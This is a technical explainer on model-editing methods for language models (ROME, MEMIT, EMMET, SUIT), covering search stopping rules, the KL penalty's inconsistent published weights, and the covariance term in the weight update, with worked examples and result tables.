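The loss is an average over prompts, so it can be much higher for a single prompt. If the new object were certain after 19 of 20 prompts, its probability after the other one could be as low as 37 per cent. The loss is also averaged over tokens, so a three-token object could meet the threshold with a probability of about 86 per cent for the whole name.

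The threshold can also fail to stop a search that has already succeeded. In the run with "German", the weight decay penalty took up two-thirds of the permitted 0.05. The KL term added 0.24 by the third update, so the search couldn't have stopped there even if the model had given "German" a probability of 1. A search like this continues until the KL term falls or the steps run out.

### Too many steps

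The original results suggest that ROME fits the edit prompt more closely than other wordings. After ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, the new object was on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one on the edit prompt, but only 62.7 points more probable on paraphrases. On GPT-J, the differences were 99.4 and 74.1 points. The paraphrase scores of 96.4 and 99.1 don't reflect this gap because they measure only how often the new object is more probable than the old one, not by how much.

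The search uses many prefixes but only one wording of the fact, so a difference between the edit prompt and paraphrases is unsurprising. Ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL showed a larger difference than ROME, with a lead of 98.8 points on the edit prompt and 46.6 on paraphrases.

Editing also gives the new object a far larger lead in probability than the model gives the true object in facts it learned from training. Before the edits, GPT-2 XL rated the true object only 4.8 percentage points more probable than the false one, on average. That average includes many facts the model hadn't learned, so it exaggerates the contrast.

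In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison, with facts that the models already knew, and argue that the search for the target vector runs too long. The published version of the study, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Preteepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), reports that the search typically ends with the new object at an average probability of 95 to 100 per cent. Unedited models gave facts they already knew an average probability of 39 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 52 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 49 per cent in Llama-3-8B.

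Their alternative to a loss threshold, Most-Probable Early Stopping, ends the search as soon as the new object is the most probable next token after every prompt in the loop. An object can rank first with a probability of only 30 per cent, so this rule can stop the search much earlier.

The next table gives results from the first version of the study for MEMIT and EMMET, the batch version of ROME. The probabilities are for the new objects after the edit.

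| Method | Model | Model's own facts | Edited facts, usual stop | Edited facts, early stop | Seconds per edit, usual stop | Seconds per edit, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| EMMET | Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 6.61 | 1.86 |
| EMMET | Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 7.65 | 1.86 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
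| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 4.84 | 2.79 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 8.71 | 3.31 |

The times give a rough idea of how many steps early stopping needs. Gupta and colleagues give 20 steps as the usual maximum. If the steps take up most of the time and are about equally long, early stopping on Llama-3-8B used at most about eight steps with MEMIT and five with EMMET. If each edit also includes a fixed amount of other work, the true numbers are lower. By this estimate, more than half of the usual search takes place after the new object has become the top prediction.

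Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the shorter search did less damage over 10,000 edits, made in 100 successive batches of 100. With early stopping, MEMIT's overall CounterFact score rose from 67.9 to 77.4 on Llama-2-7B and from 50.1 to 62.2 on Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit, a 2024 method that adds a projection step to MEMIT, improved from 56.7 to 72.9 and from 61.9 to 72.8 on the same models. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the first version of the study gave lower scores for MEMIT with early stopping (73.9 and 57.2) but the same scores without it.

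Early stopping mostly improved efficacy and paraphrase scores. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's neighbourhood score was 51.3 with the usual stop and 50.8 with early stopping. Both are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two objects, so early stopping didn't preserve neighbouring facts on that model.

Early stopping also delayed the decline in performance on six general language tasks, but didn't prevent it. Gupta and colleagues attribute the damage partly to excessive confidence in the edited facts. In their account, making the model too confident in one batch of facts erases earlier edits and general abilities.

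Two of their own results fit this explanation poorly. The first is that EMMET performed about the same on the general tasks with either stopping rule. It should have benefited most from early stopping, because its edited facts had the highest probabilities and changed a great deal with early stopping.

The second comes from Learn to Inference, a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 after finding that edited models overfit to new facts. It adds further penalties to the search. When Gupta and colleagues combined it with MEMIT, the new facts had probabilities of only 0.30 on Llama-2-7B and 0.29 on Llama-3-8B, lower than with early stopping. This lower confidence was not enough to protect the models, whose overall scores after 10,000 edits were just 52.6 and 50.7.

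Early stopping may also help because a shorter search can leave the target vector closer to the original state, which requires a smaller weight change. That would matter over 100 weight updates, since repeated edits make the edited matrices grow. But where δ reaches its norm limit on the first optimisation step, stopping early wouldn't shorten it.

### Too few steps

Ending the search at a high probability may be useful, because MEMIT's weight update only approximates the target vectors and so makes the new object less probable. The search ends with the new object at 95 per cent or more, but the edited models in the table give it only 65 to 77 per cent. EMMET requires the new matrix to produce the target vectors exactly, and it loses much less probability.

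MEMIT therefore needs some margin, and early stopping can remove too much of it. On GPT-2 XL, the new objects ended up with an average probability of 14 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the model's own facts. The averages on both Llama models were also lower than for their own facts, but the gap was smaller. An object with a probability of 14 per cent may no longer be the model's top prediction, even though it was when the search stopped.

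CounterFact's more lenient efficacy score would often miss this kind of failure, so zsRE is better suited to finding edits that stop too soon.

A better rule for MEMIT might test the model after the weight change, or stop at a probability above the early-stopping threshold but below 95 per cent. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the best stopping point depends on how closely the weight update reproduces the target vector. EMMET can stop at a lower probability than MEMIT and still leave the new object with a normal probability.

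There is little direct evidence on how the number of steps affects an edit. The MEMIT paper's ablations vary the layers, the type of module and λ_C, but not the number of steps. The ROME paper tests different prefixes and edit layers, but doesn't explain why it uses 20 steps. Early stopping is the closest thing to a test of step count, but it gives each fact a different number of steps and also changes the final probability. An experiment to isolate the effect would vary only the number of steps, keep the learning rate and norm limit fixed, and score both single edits and long sequences of edits. Both 20 and 25 steps have worked, but nobody has shown that either is the best setting.

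### How long the search takes

ROME takes about two seconds per edit on GPT-2 XL. MEND takes only about a tenth of a second, but it first needs hours or days of training. On GPT-J, ROME takes about 4.4 seconds per edit, or 12.29 hours for 10,000 edits.

MEMIT takes 6.54 hours to find 10,000 target vectors on GPT-J, or about 2.4 seconds each. Computing and applying the weight changes takes another 0.90 hours. Finding the vectors therefore accounts for 88 per cent of the total time, which is why early stopping saves so much.

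The published MEMIT code searches for one vector at a time, but it could run many searches together, or save the vectors and reuse them, because every search uses the same unedited model. A sequence of ROME edits can't do this, because each search can start only after the previous weight change.

These times appear to leave out the one-off collection of ordinary keys for the covariance term. Gupta, Lu and colleagues report in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that this takes 36 hours on one graphics card for GPT-J and about 40 hours for Llama-2-7B. In this step, MEMIT originally processed about 44 million tokens for every layer it edited. At 2.4 seconds per vector, the search would have to cover roughly 55,000 facts to take as long as the collection.

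## What the KL term protects, and how strongly it is weighted

The search for the target vector favours any change at the subject's name that makes "Paris" more probable, including some that would also alter what the model writes about the Space Needle in general. ROME includes the KL term to discourage these broader changes. Published values for its weight differ by a factor of 1,600, and ROME's code compares a different prediction from the one in the paper's formula.

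### Essence drift

Meng and colleagues call it essence drift when an edit also changes what kind of thing the subject is. In their example, they used constrained fine-tuning, the baseline that limits how far each weight can move, to change Liberty Island's location to Scotland in GPT-2 XL. The edited model then described the island as a university, with a "campus" that was home to the University of Edinburgh's medical school.

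After the same edit with ROME, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. This fits the new location, but we can't tell from the sentence whether the model would still call the place an island. One passage per method is weak evidence that ROME protects the subject better.

ROME's edits sometimes drifted too. When Meng and colleagues changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game in one passage as a standard for Microsoft Office, though in another it still mentioned a game studio. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model almost always stopped describing it as a game. After ROME made the same edit in GPT-J, the model still wrote about a game, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the larger model's greater memory capacity.

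They also describe drift as hard to detect with numbers and easier to spot by reading. Drift might even raise CounterFact's consistency score. The reference texts for this edit would be articles about other Microsoft products, so a passage about Office could score well.

Some edits are meant to change the subject's essence. Another of the paper's examples changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After that edit, the model ought to complete "Pierre Curie is a" with "physician" more often and "physicist" less often, so a penalty on changes to the model's predictions for that prompt works against the edit. The penalty does not conflict with an edit to the Space Needle's location in this way.

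The KL term also preserves the model's mistakes, because it compares the edited model with the original one and not with the facts. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL continued a prompt about the footballer Ivan Gudelj with a story in which he uses special abilities to rescue a kidnapped girl. For a subject like Gudelj, the term protects a description that was already wrong.

### KL divergence and the essence prompt

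KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here x runs over every possible next token. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

In ROME's objective, P is the model's prediction with the trial vector v in place, and Q is the prediction of the unchanged model:

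KL(P(x | p′, with m = v), P(x | p′))

The prompt p′ is the essence prompt, "{subject} is a". ROME adds random prefixes to the edit prompt but not to p′.

Suppose the unchanged model completes "Space Needle is a" with "tower", "landmark" or "restaurant", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A trial vector changes them to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The divergence is

0.3 log(0.3/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = −0.208 + 0 + 0.555 = 0.347

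or about 0.35 nats. Almost all of the cost comes from "restaurant", which has become four times as probable.

The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the original first, the same shift gives 0.28 nats. The two orders differ more when an edit makes a very improbable word much more likely. If "campus" rises from 0.001 to 0.2 after "Liberty Island is a", and "island" falls from 0.8 to 0.601, the divergence is 0.89 nats with the edited model first and 0.22 with the original first.

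The reverse holds when an edit removes a word. If the original model gives "tower" and "landmark" a probability of 0.5 each and the edited model gives "landmark" all of it, ROME's version of the divergence is 0.69 nats. If the original distribution came first, the divergence would be infinite. ROME's version therefore penalises new descriptions of the subject more heavily than the loss of old ones, which suits the Liberty Island case.

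The code matches the formula and computes KL(edited, original). Its arguments look reversed because PyTorch's divergence function takes Q first and P second when computing KL(P, Q), so the code passes the original distribution before the edited one. Shi and colleagues write the term for JEEP in the same direction.

### Which prediction the code compares

The formula compares the two predictions for the word that follows "Space Needle is a". ROME's code runs the model on that whole prompt but compares the predictions at the last subject token, where it inserted the trial vector. These are predictions for the word straight after "Space Needle".

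The words "is a" come after the subject's last token, so they can't influence the prediction there, and replacing them with any other words would leave the penalty the same. Shi and colleagues describe the term as the code computes it, as a penalty on the output at the subject's last token. JEEP applies the term only to the addition it makes in a low layer, not to the one in a high layer.

The word after a name is often "is", "in" or a comma, which has little to do with what the name refers to. A trial vector could make "restaurant" the most likely word after "Space Needle is a" with almost no penalty, as long as "is" remained about as likely after the name. If Meng and colleagues used this version in their published experiments, it may be one reason ROME's edits sometimes drifted.

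The trial vector changes the residual stream at the last subject token, and the model predicts the next word from the top of that stream. A vector that strongly encodes "Paris" might therefore make the model write "Paris" immediately after "Space Needle", before any verb. The KL term penalises this directly. As implemented, it probably does more to keep sentences about the subject grammatical than to preserve the subject's essence.

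This also weakens the conflict with edits such as the one to Pierre Curie, because the words that can follow his name are much the same for a physician as for a physicist.

### Conflicting values for λ_KL

Meng and colleagues print ROME's objective without a coefficient on the KL term, which amounts to a weight of 1. But in the appendix, they refer to a λ in that equation and set it to 100. In the MEMIT paper, they list the weight as 0.0625 by default in ROME's code for GPT-J.

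The MEMIT paper's objective has no KL term, and its settings for MEMIT include no weight for one. Yet Shi and colleagues list a weight of 0.0625 among the settings they took from MEMIT. The released method seems to use the term, since it contributed to the loss in the MEMIT run mentioned earlier, which changed a person's native language to German.

The ROME commands in the instructions for *belief-localization*, Google's code repository for Hase and colleagues' study, set the KL weight to 1. A command there for constrained fine-tuning sets it to 0.0625.

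| Method | λ_KL | Where the value appears |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1, by implication | Objective in the ROME paper |
| ROME | 100 | Appendix to the ROME paper |
| ROME on GPT-J | 0.0625 | MEMIT paper, as the default in ROME's code |
| MEMIT | None given | Objective and settings in the MEMIT paper |
| ROME, MEMIT and JEEP | 0.0625 | Settings of Shi and colleagues |
| PMET, a later variant of MEMIT | 1 | Settings of Shi and colleagues |
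| ROME | 1 | Commands published by Google |

The best-supported default KL weight for the released methods is 0.0625. The code alone can't confirm this number because it reads the weight from a separate settings file. However, a hidden scaling factor in the code can't explain the differences in the reported weights, because the code sums the divergence over the whole vocabulary and divides only by the number of essence prompts, which is one.

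The figure of 100 could come from an earlier version of the loss. The appendix's weight decay doesn't match the code's default either. If an earlier version averaged the divergence over the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary instead of summing it, a weight of 100 would be equivalent to 0.002 in the current code. The figure could also be a misprint for 0.01. Both explanations are guesses, but either would put the original weight below the current default instead of far above it.

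Shi and colleagues say they use the original paper's ROME settings, but their KL weight of 0.0625 is not the value printed there. They presumably copied the code's defaults. Researchers who report using "the original settings" may therefore be using a weight 1,600 times smaller than the one in the original appendix.

### What the weight does to the search

The KL term is traded off against the loss on the new object, so its weight determines how much the search can change the subject to make "Paris" more probable. A probability of one half for "Paris" contributes 0.69 to the loss. The next table shows how much the shift from "tower" to "restaurant" would add to the loss, and how large the divergence can be when ROME's search stops at a total loss of 0.05.

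| λ_KL | Added to the loss by a shift of 0.35 nats | Largest divergence at which the search can stop | Most probability that can have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.02 | 0.8 nats | 63 points |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 nats | 16 points |
| 100 | 35 | 0.0005 nats | 1.6 points |

The last column is an upper limit on how much probability moved from some words to others, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. In the example, 30 percentage points moved from "tower" to "restaurant".

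At the default weight, that shift adds about as much to the loss as a drop in the probability of "Paris" from 50 to 49 per cent. It would use 0.02 of the permitted 0.05, so the search could still stop early once "Paris" reached about 97 per cent, if weight decay added nothing. The term therefore has only a mild influence on which of the vectors that achieve the edit is chosen.

A weight of 1 makes the search noticeably stricter, since most of the same shift would have to be undone before the search could stop early. At a weight of 100, leaving the model unedited would give a lower loss. If "Paris" starts at 1 per cent, the loss before any change is 4.6, so a vector that shifts the predictions by more than 0.046 nats has a higher loss than no edit, even if it makes "Paris" certain.

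ROME's high efficacy doesn't rule out a weight of 100. The trial vector has 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2 XL, and some directions may make "Paris" probable after the edit prompt while barely changing the prediction after the name. But the search would have to find such a direction within 20 steps, and the KL term would have no effect on the first step, whatever its weight. Before that step, the edited and original predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

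At the published learning rate, that first update is also large. From the second step on, the KL term has a gradient, so λ_KL affects the updates. A high weight mainly changes the direction of the steps, since Adam rescales their length. With λ_KL at 100, the next few steps would probably serve mostly to restore the original predictions after the name.

In the run with "German", the KL term had reached 0.24 by the third update. If the run used the default weight, the divergence was about 3.8 nats, eleven times that of the shift from "tower" to "restaurant". The new object then had a probability of about 8 per cent, which gives a loss of about 2.5. Even a very large change in the predictions therefore added only about a tenth as much to the total loss as the new fact did.

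### Damage outside the comparison

A low KL term guarantees little about the finished edit, because it measures the change in one prediction about one subject, and the optimisation computes it before any weights change.

The KL term gives only limited protection to other facts about the edited subject. When the model completes "The Space Needle was designed by", attention at the end of the prompt draws on the state at the last subject token. The trial vector alters that state, but the KL term compares only the model's predictions at the name itself. A vector could therefore erase the architect without changing the prediction for the word right after the name. Hase and colleagues' essence measure covers the words after "is a", but not the architect.

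The search also never runs a prompt about another subject. It alters one vector at one token, but the edited matrix acts on every token of every text. Where keys overlap, the edit can change the output for other towers too, however good the target vector is. ROME and MEMIT rely on the covariance term to handle this problem.

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) measured how such leakage happens in Llama 3 8B. They collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and separated the directions that most keys share from those that vary between subjects. After 1,000 edits in ten batches, they calculated how much of the weight change's effect at the first edited layer came through the shared directions.

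| Prompts about | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited subject, original wording | 28% | 46% | 0.4% |
| The edited subject, paraphrased | 29% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Neighbouring subjects | 68% | 81% | 2% |

With MEMIT, most of the effect on neighbours came from features the names share. The KL term can't reduce this, because it affects only the target vector and these features are part of the key. SUIT, the method Park and colleagues propose, removes the shared directions from the key before it changes the weights, which explains its low figures.

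The researchers also compared the residual streams of the original and edited models on a passage of news text. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the largest changes tended to fall on the last tokens of names, such as "ner" in "Donner".

The penalty also applies to the exact target vector, which MEMIT's weight update only approximates. The search computes the KL term for the Space Needle without the other edits in the batch, and MEMIT does not recheck the prediction afterwards.

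### Evidence on whether the term helps

The original papers and the JEEP study don't isolate the KL term's effect. Their ablations change the prefixes, the layers, the type of module, λ_C or the parts of the model that receive an edit, but not λ_KL. Running the released code with λ_KL at zero would be an easy test, but it would need a measure of the subject's other properties, which CounterFact's main scores don't provide.

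Shi and colleagues used a KL weight of 1 for PMET and 0.0625 for MEMIT. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, PMET scored 99.5 on efficacy and 92.8 on paraphrases, against 98.9 and 88.6 for MEMIT, so a weight sixteen times higher evidently doesn't prevent successful edits. PMET's neighbourhood score was lower, at 71.4 against 73.7, so the heavier penalty brought no visible gain there. But PMET also used a lower learning rate, more steps and a λ_C of 6,000 instead of 15,000, and the lower λ_C could by itself explain the lower neighbourhood score.

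The ROME commands for Hase and colleagues' study suggest the same. If the published results used a KL weight of 1, ROME achieved its high rewrite scores in that study with a penalty weighted well above its default.

SUIT removes the penalty altogether. Park and colleagues write the usual search as the loss on the new object plus a regulariser R, which they describe as a guard against overfitting to the new fact. They then drop R and restrict the form of the change instead. Their search looks for two directions of unit length, w₁ and w₂, and swaps the residual stream's components along them:

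δ′ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)w₁ + (h·w₁ − h·w₂)w₂

Moving along w₁ is meant to make the new object more probable, and moving along w₂ is meant to make the old object less probable. A small penalty keeps the two directions distinct. Park and colleagues argue that R is unnecessary because the change is confined to two dimensions.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the search chooses the two dimensions itself. The formula simplifies to

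δ′ = −(h·(w₁ − w₂))(w₁ − w₂)

so the whole change lies along the single direction w₁ − w₂, and the search can point that direction almost anywhere. What the formula restricts is the length of the change, which h determines once the search has chosen the directions. If w₁ and w₂ are at right angles, the swap also leaves the length of the residual stream as it was. None of this specifically prevents a change in the subject's essence.

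The results are still much better than those of methods that keep a regulariser. The table gives scores after 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The tests are stricter than the original ones. The model has to generate the right object, and the neighbourhood prompts include only facts that it answered correctly before editing, so an editor that did no damage would score 100 on neighbours.

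| Model | Measure | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | Efficacy | 76.2 | 97.3 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Neighbours | 28.2 | 31.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-J | Efficacy | 92.0 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| GPT-J | Neighbours | 35.8 | 49.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Efficacy | 83.0 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Neighbours | 9.2 | 43.4 | 72.3 |

Much of the gain probably comes from the changed key, since the neighbourhood score measures leakage between subjects. Park and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Llama 3. With the new search and an ordinary key, the overall score was lower than the full method's 86.8 but still above AlphaEdit's 55.8. An editor can therefore do without the usual regulariser if it changes the search in this way. The test doesn't show how ROME or MEMIT would perform with their own search but no KL term.

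Another of their measurements suggests that the usual search changes more than it needs to. They split the δ it finds into a part along w₁ and w₂ and a part at right angles to them. The first part made up only 24 per cent of the squared length, but adding it alone gave the new object an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for adding the second part alone.

Park and colleagues take this as evidence that w₁ and w₂ are the directions that matter most for an edit. But the remainder worked nearly as well, so the usual δ contains at least two largely separate ways of producing the new object, either of which would have made it the most probable next word in a typical case. Little in an ordinary search favours using only one of them, because at a weight of 0.0625 the KL term adds only a very small penalty for the excess.

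## Writing the fact into the weights

Once the editing program has a key and a target vector for the Space Needle, it can change the weights. ROME and MEMIT each solve a least-squares problem for a new MLP output matrix. Both solutions contain the covariance term, which determines how far the layer's other outputs move.

### ROME's rank-one update

As before, W₀ is the old matrix, Ŵ is the new one and K₀ holds the ordinary keys. ROME has to minimise

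‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The textbook way to handle an equality constraint is to add it to the objective, multiplied by an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier), and set the derivative to zero:

L = ½‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

∂L/∂Ŵ = (Ŵ − W₀)K₀K₀ᵀ − Λk*ᵀ = 0

Write C for K₀K₀ᵀ. This square matrix records how heavily ordinary keys use each direction of the key space. If C has an inverse, the second line becomes

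Ŵ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Only Λ is still unknown, and the constraint supplies it. Multiplying both sides by k* and putting v* on the left gives

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator is the residual r, the gap between the output the edit needs and the one the matrix produces now.

Meng and colleagues start from a stronger assumption, that training left W₀ as the best least-squares fit to some set of stored keys and values. Nobody can check this for a real model, but the formula doesn't depend on it. The derivation above only requires the old outputs to stay the same, whether or not they were a good fit.

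The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k. Its output changes by

r × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit moves every affected output in the same direction, the one that changes Seattle to Paris for the Space Needle. An output moves further the more closely its key resembles the Space Needle's, after C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

### A worked example

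In a small example, W₀ is the 2×2 identity matrix, so it returns each key unchanged. Ordinary text supplies the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, so C = diag(4, 1) and the second direction is the rarely used one. The edit should make k* = (1, 1) produce v* = (2, 1).

The current output is (1, 1), so r = (1, 0). Next,

C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1.25

and the change to the matrix is

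r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / 1.25 = [[0.2, 0.8], [0, 0]]

The edited key now gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2 in the first position, as required. Four-fifths of the change is in the column for the rarely used direction. The edit shifts the output by 0.2 for each of the four common keys and by 0.8 for the one rare key, so the total squared damage is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8.

An update that ignored C would split the change evenly, as [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]]. It would fit the new fact just as well, but the outputs for all five old keys would shift by 0.5, for a total squared change of 1.25.

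The covariance term lowers the total damage but raises the damage to the rare key from 0.5 to 0.8. If the keys of other towers lie mostly in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, an update that is best for text in general may be a poor one for these neighbours of the Space Needle.

For any edit, the smallest possible damage is

‖r‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The damage grows with the square of the residual, so a target vector twice as far from the current output does four times as much damage. This is another reason for early stopping.

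The denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, measures how unusual the key is. If C is an average over ordinary keys instead of a sum, the denominator's mean over those same keys is exactly the number of dimensions (16,384 in GPT-J). An exact edit to a key with that value shifts the layer's ordinary outputs by about 1/128 of the residual's length (the square root of 1/16,384). One edit is therefore nearly harmless on average, but thousands together may not be.

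### MEMIT's batch update

For a batch with keys K_E and target values V_E at this layer, the residuals are R = V_E − W₀K_E. MEMIT's change Δ minimises the damage to old outputs plus the error on the new facts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔC₀ + (ΔK_E − R)K_Eᵀ = 0

and therefore

Δ = RK_Eᵀ(C₀ + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ does the job that C does in ROME, with a weight attached:

C₀ = λ_C × (average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys)

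The effect of that weight is easiest to see with a single fact. The formula then reduces to ROME's change multiplied by

q / (1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

so MEMIT makes the same change as ROME at the same layer, only smaller. In the example q is 1.25, so it writes 56 per cent of what was wanted and the edited key produces 1.56 instead of 2. If C₀ is ten times larger, q falls to 0.125 and only 11 per cent goes in.

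In ROME the same tenfold increase would make no difference, because C appears in both the numerator and the denominator and the factor cancels. ROME therefore has no equivalent of λ_C. The covariance term controls both the shape and the size of the change in MEMIT, but only the shape in ROME, where the equality constraint fixes the size.

### What λ_C does

Meng and colleagues set λ_C to 15,000 on GPT-J and 20,000 on GPT-NeoX. Multiplying an average by 15,000 gives a sum over 15,000 typical keys, so λ_C can be read as the number of associations already stored in the layer, each weighted the same as a new fact. On GPT-J, a single edit is weighed against 15,000 old keys, while a batch of 10,000 edits has nearly as much weight as those keys, so the same λ_C protects the model less in a large batch than in a small one.

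The next table applies the q/(1 + q) formula to a single edit at one layer of GPT-J. The middle column is for a key as unusual as the average token's in ordinary text, and the last column is for a key ten times as unusual.

| λ_C | Share written, ordinary key | Share written, key ten times as unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 94% |
| 15,000 | 52% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 62% |

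The damage to old outputs is proportional to the square of the share of the edit that is written. For an ordinary key, reducing that share from 94 to 62 per cent loses a third of the edit but removes more than half of the damage. At very high weights, little damage is left to remove, and the edit itself disappears.

In MEMIT's ablation, specificity and fluency rose steadily as Meng and colleagues raised the weight λ_C, while efficacy and generalisation fell. The overall score peaked at a λ_C of around 10,000, close to the value they use.

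Subject names probably behave more like the last column than the middle one. In the study that introduced EMMET, Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 single edits with a later, more stable implementation of ROME and with MEMIT confined to one layer. On GPT-J, both methods left the new object 99.8 percentage points more probable than the old one on the edit prompt, which would be surprising if MEMIT had written only half of each edit. The last token of a name is presumably rarer than the commas and articles in ordinary text, so its key has a higher q.

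The compromise did show on Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Method, one layer | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 97.9 | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 97.9 | 75.2 | 89.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 97.3 | 81.9 | 92.3 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.1 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 96.7 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 91.7 | 82.8 | 90.9 |

On Llama-2, MEMIT scored five points lower than ROME on paraphrases and two points higher on neighbours, as expected given that it writes a smaller share of the same change. Meng and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with small batches on GPT-J, where ROME generalised better but preserved neighbours slightly less well, and they also attributed it to ROME's hard constraint. But they edited six layers with MEMIT and one with ROME, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the number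 of layers.

### Estimating the statistic from Wikipedia

Neither method has access to the keys that a model stored during training. But the formulas use these keys, K₀, only through the product K₀K₀ᵀ, which can be estimated from a sample of text.

Meng and colleagues drew random articles from a May 2020 Wikipedia snapshot and ran each through the model, up to its maximum input length. At every token they recorded the vector k that enters the MLP output matrix and added the outer product kkᵀ to the total. On GPT-J this gives a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix for each edited layer, which takes up about a gigabyte at the 32-bit precision they used.

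The calculation doesn't subtract the mean key, so the result isn't strictly a covariance (the papers call it "uncentered"). Keeping the mean is right here because, if all keys share a component, a change along it shifts every output, and a centred statistic would not capture that effect.

MEMIT's derivation assumes that the stored keys resemble a random sample of the layer's inputs, and this assumption affects what the update preserves.

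- Protection follows frequency. Every token in the sample counts equally, so the statistic says far more about "the" and "of" than about the last tokens of names, which are the places where these methods think facts are stored.
- Wikipedia stands in for everything the model does. A direction that matters for program code or casual conversation, but seldom appears in encyclopaedia articles, looks nearly free to the update.
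- All changes of the same length cost the same. A shift in an output may leave the model's next word untouched or alter it completely, and C can't distinguish the two.

A sample of subject names might protect other subjects better, at some risk to grammar and common words. Some later descriptions suggest that ROME and MEMIT already use such a sample. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers typically encode K₀ from 100,000 random fact triples from Wikipedia. But the appendix to the ROME paper states that the sample isn't restricted to subject words.

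### How many keys the estimate needs

The published sample sizes don't agree. Meng and colleagues write that they collected 100,000 key vectors for ROME. For MEMIT, they report using 100,000 "samples of Wikitext" on GPT-J and 50,000 on GPT-NeoX. In their 2025 study of precomputation, Gupta and colleagues count about 44 million vectors for each edited layer.

Dividing 44 million by 100,000 gives 440, a plausible number of tokens for a short article. The 100,000 samples were therefore probably texts, not vectors as the ROME appendix says. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two figures.

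The long wait before the first edit is due to the larger number. Computing the statistic for one layer takes about 1.5 hours on GPT-2 XL, 6 hours on GPT-J and 8 hours on Llama-2-7B, and MEMIT needs it for every layer in its range. The statistic is computed only once per layer, but MEMIT has to compute a new matrix inverse for every batch. This is the slowest part of its weight update after the target vectors are ready.

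Gupta and colleagues asked how small the sample could be. Each key adds one outer product to the matrix that MEMIT inverts, and a matrix with d dimensions has no inverse until it contains at least d independent ones. A single edit supplies one of them, so ordinary text has to supply d − 1, or 6,399 keys for GPT-2 XL and 16,383 for GPT-J. (ROME and EMMET invert C alone, so strictly they need one more.)

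A sample with only just enough keys to make the matrix invertible was too small. With about that many keys on GPT-2 XL, EMMET's efficacy for single edits fell from 99.9 to 50.4, no better than chance, and its overall score fell from 83.6 to 49.9. The worked example suggests that this happens because changes in directions that a tiny sample happens to miss are barely penalised. The update therefore puts most of the change in those directions, where it affects keys from the rest of the language.

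Doubling the sample fixed the problem on the older models. With about 32,000 keys for GPT-J and 12,800 for GPT-2 XL, less than 0.08 per cent of the original 44 million, the scores were nearly the same as with the full set. Gupta and colleagues tested this for batches of 1 to 1,024 facts.

Llama-2-7B needed a larger sample. At twice the minimum, EMMET stayed within 95 per cent of its full performance, but MEMIT did not for small batches. With fewer than ten edits, MEMIT's matrix sometimes could not be inverted, which suggests that many of the sampled keys were nearly combinations of one another. A small regularisation term solved that, and at ten times the minimum both methods came reliably close to their usual scores. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum as a general rule, which is below 0.4 per cent of the original sample and takes minutes.

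By that standard, 100,000 keys would have been a reasonable sample for the original experiments, at about 6 times the key dimension of GPT-J and 16 times that of GPT-2 XL.

The study measured only CounterFact scores after a single update. It didn't test sequential editing or general language tasks, where small errors in C could matter more. So far, the shortcut is best supported for one-off batches.

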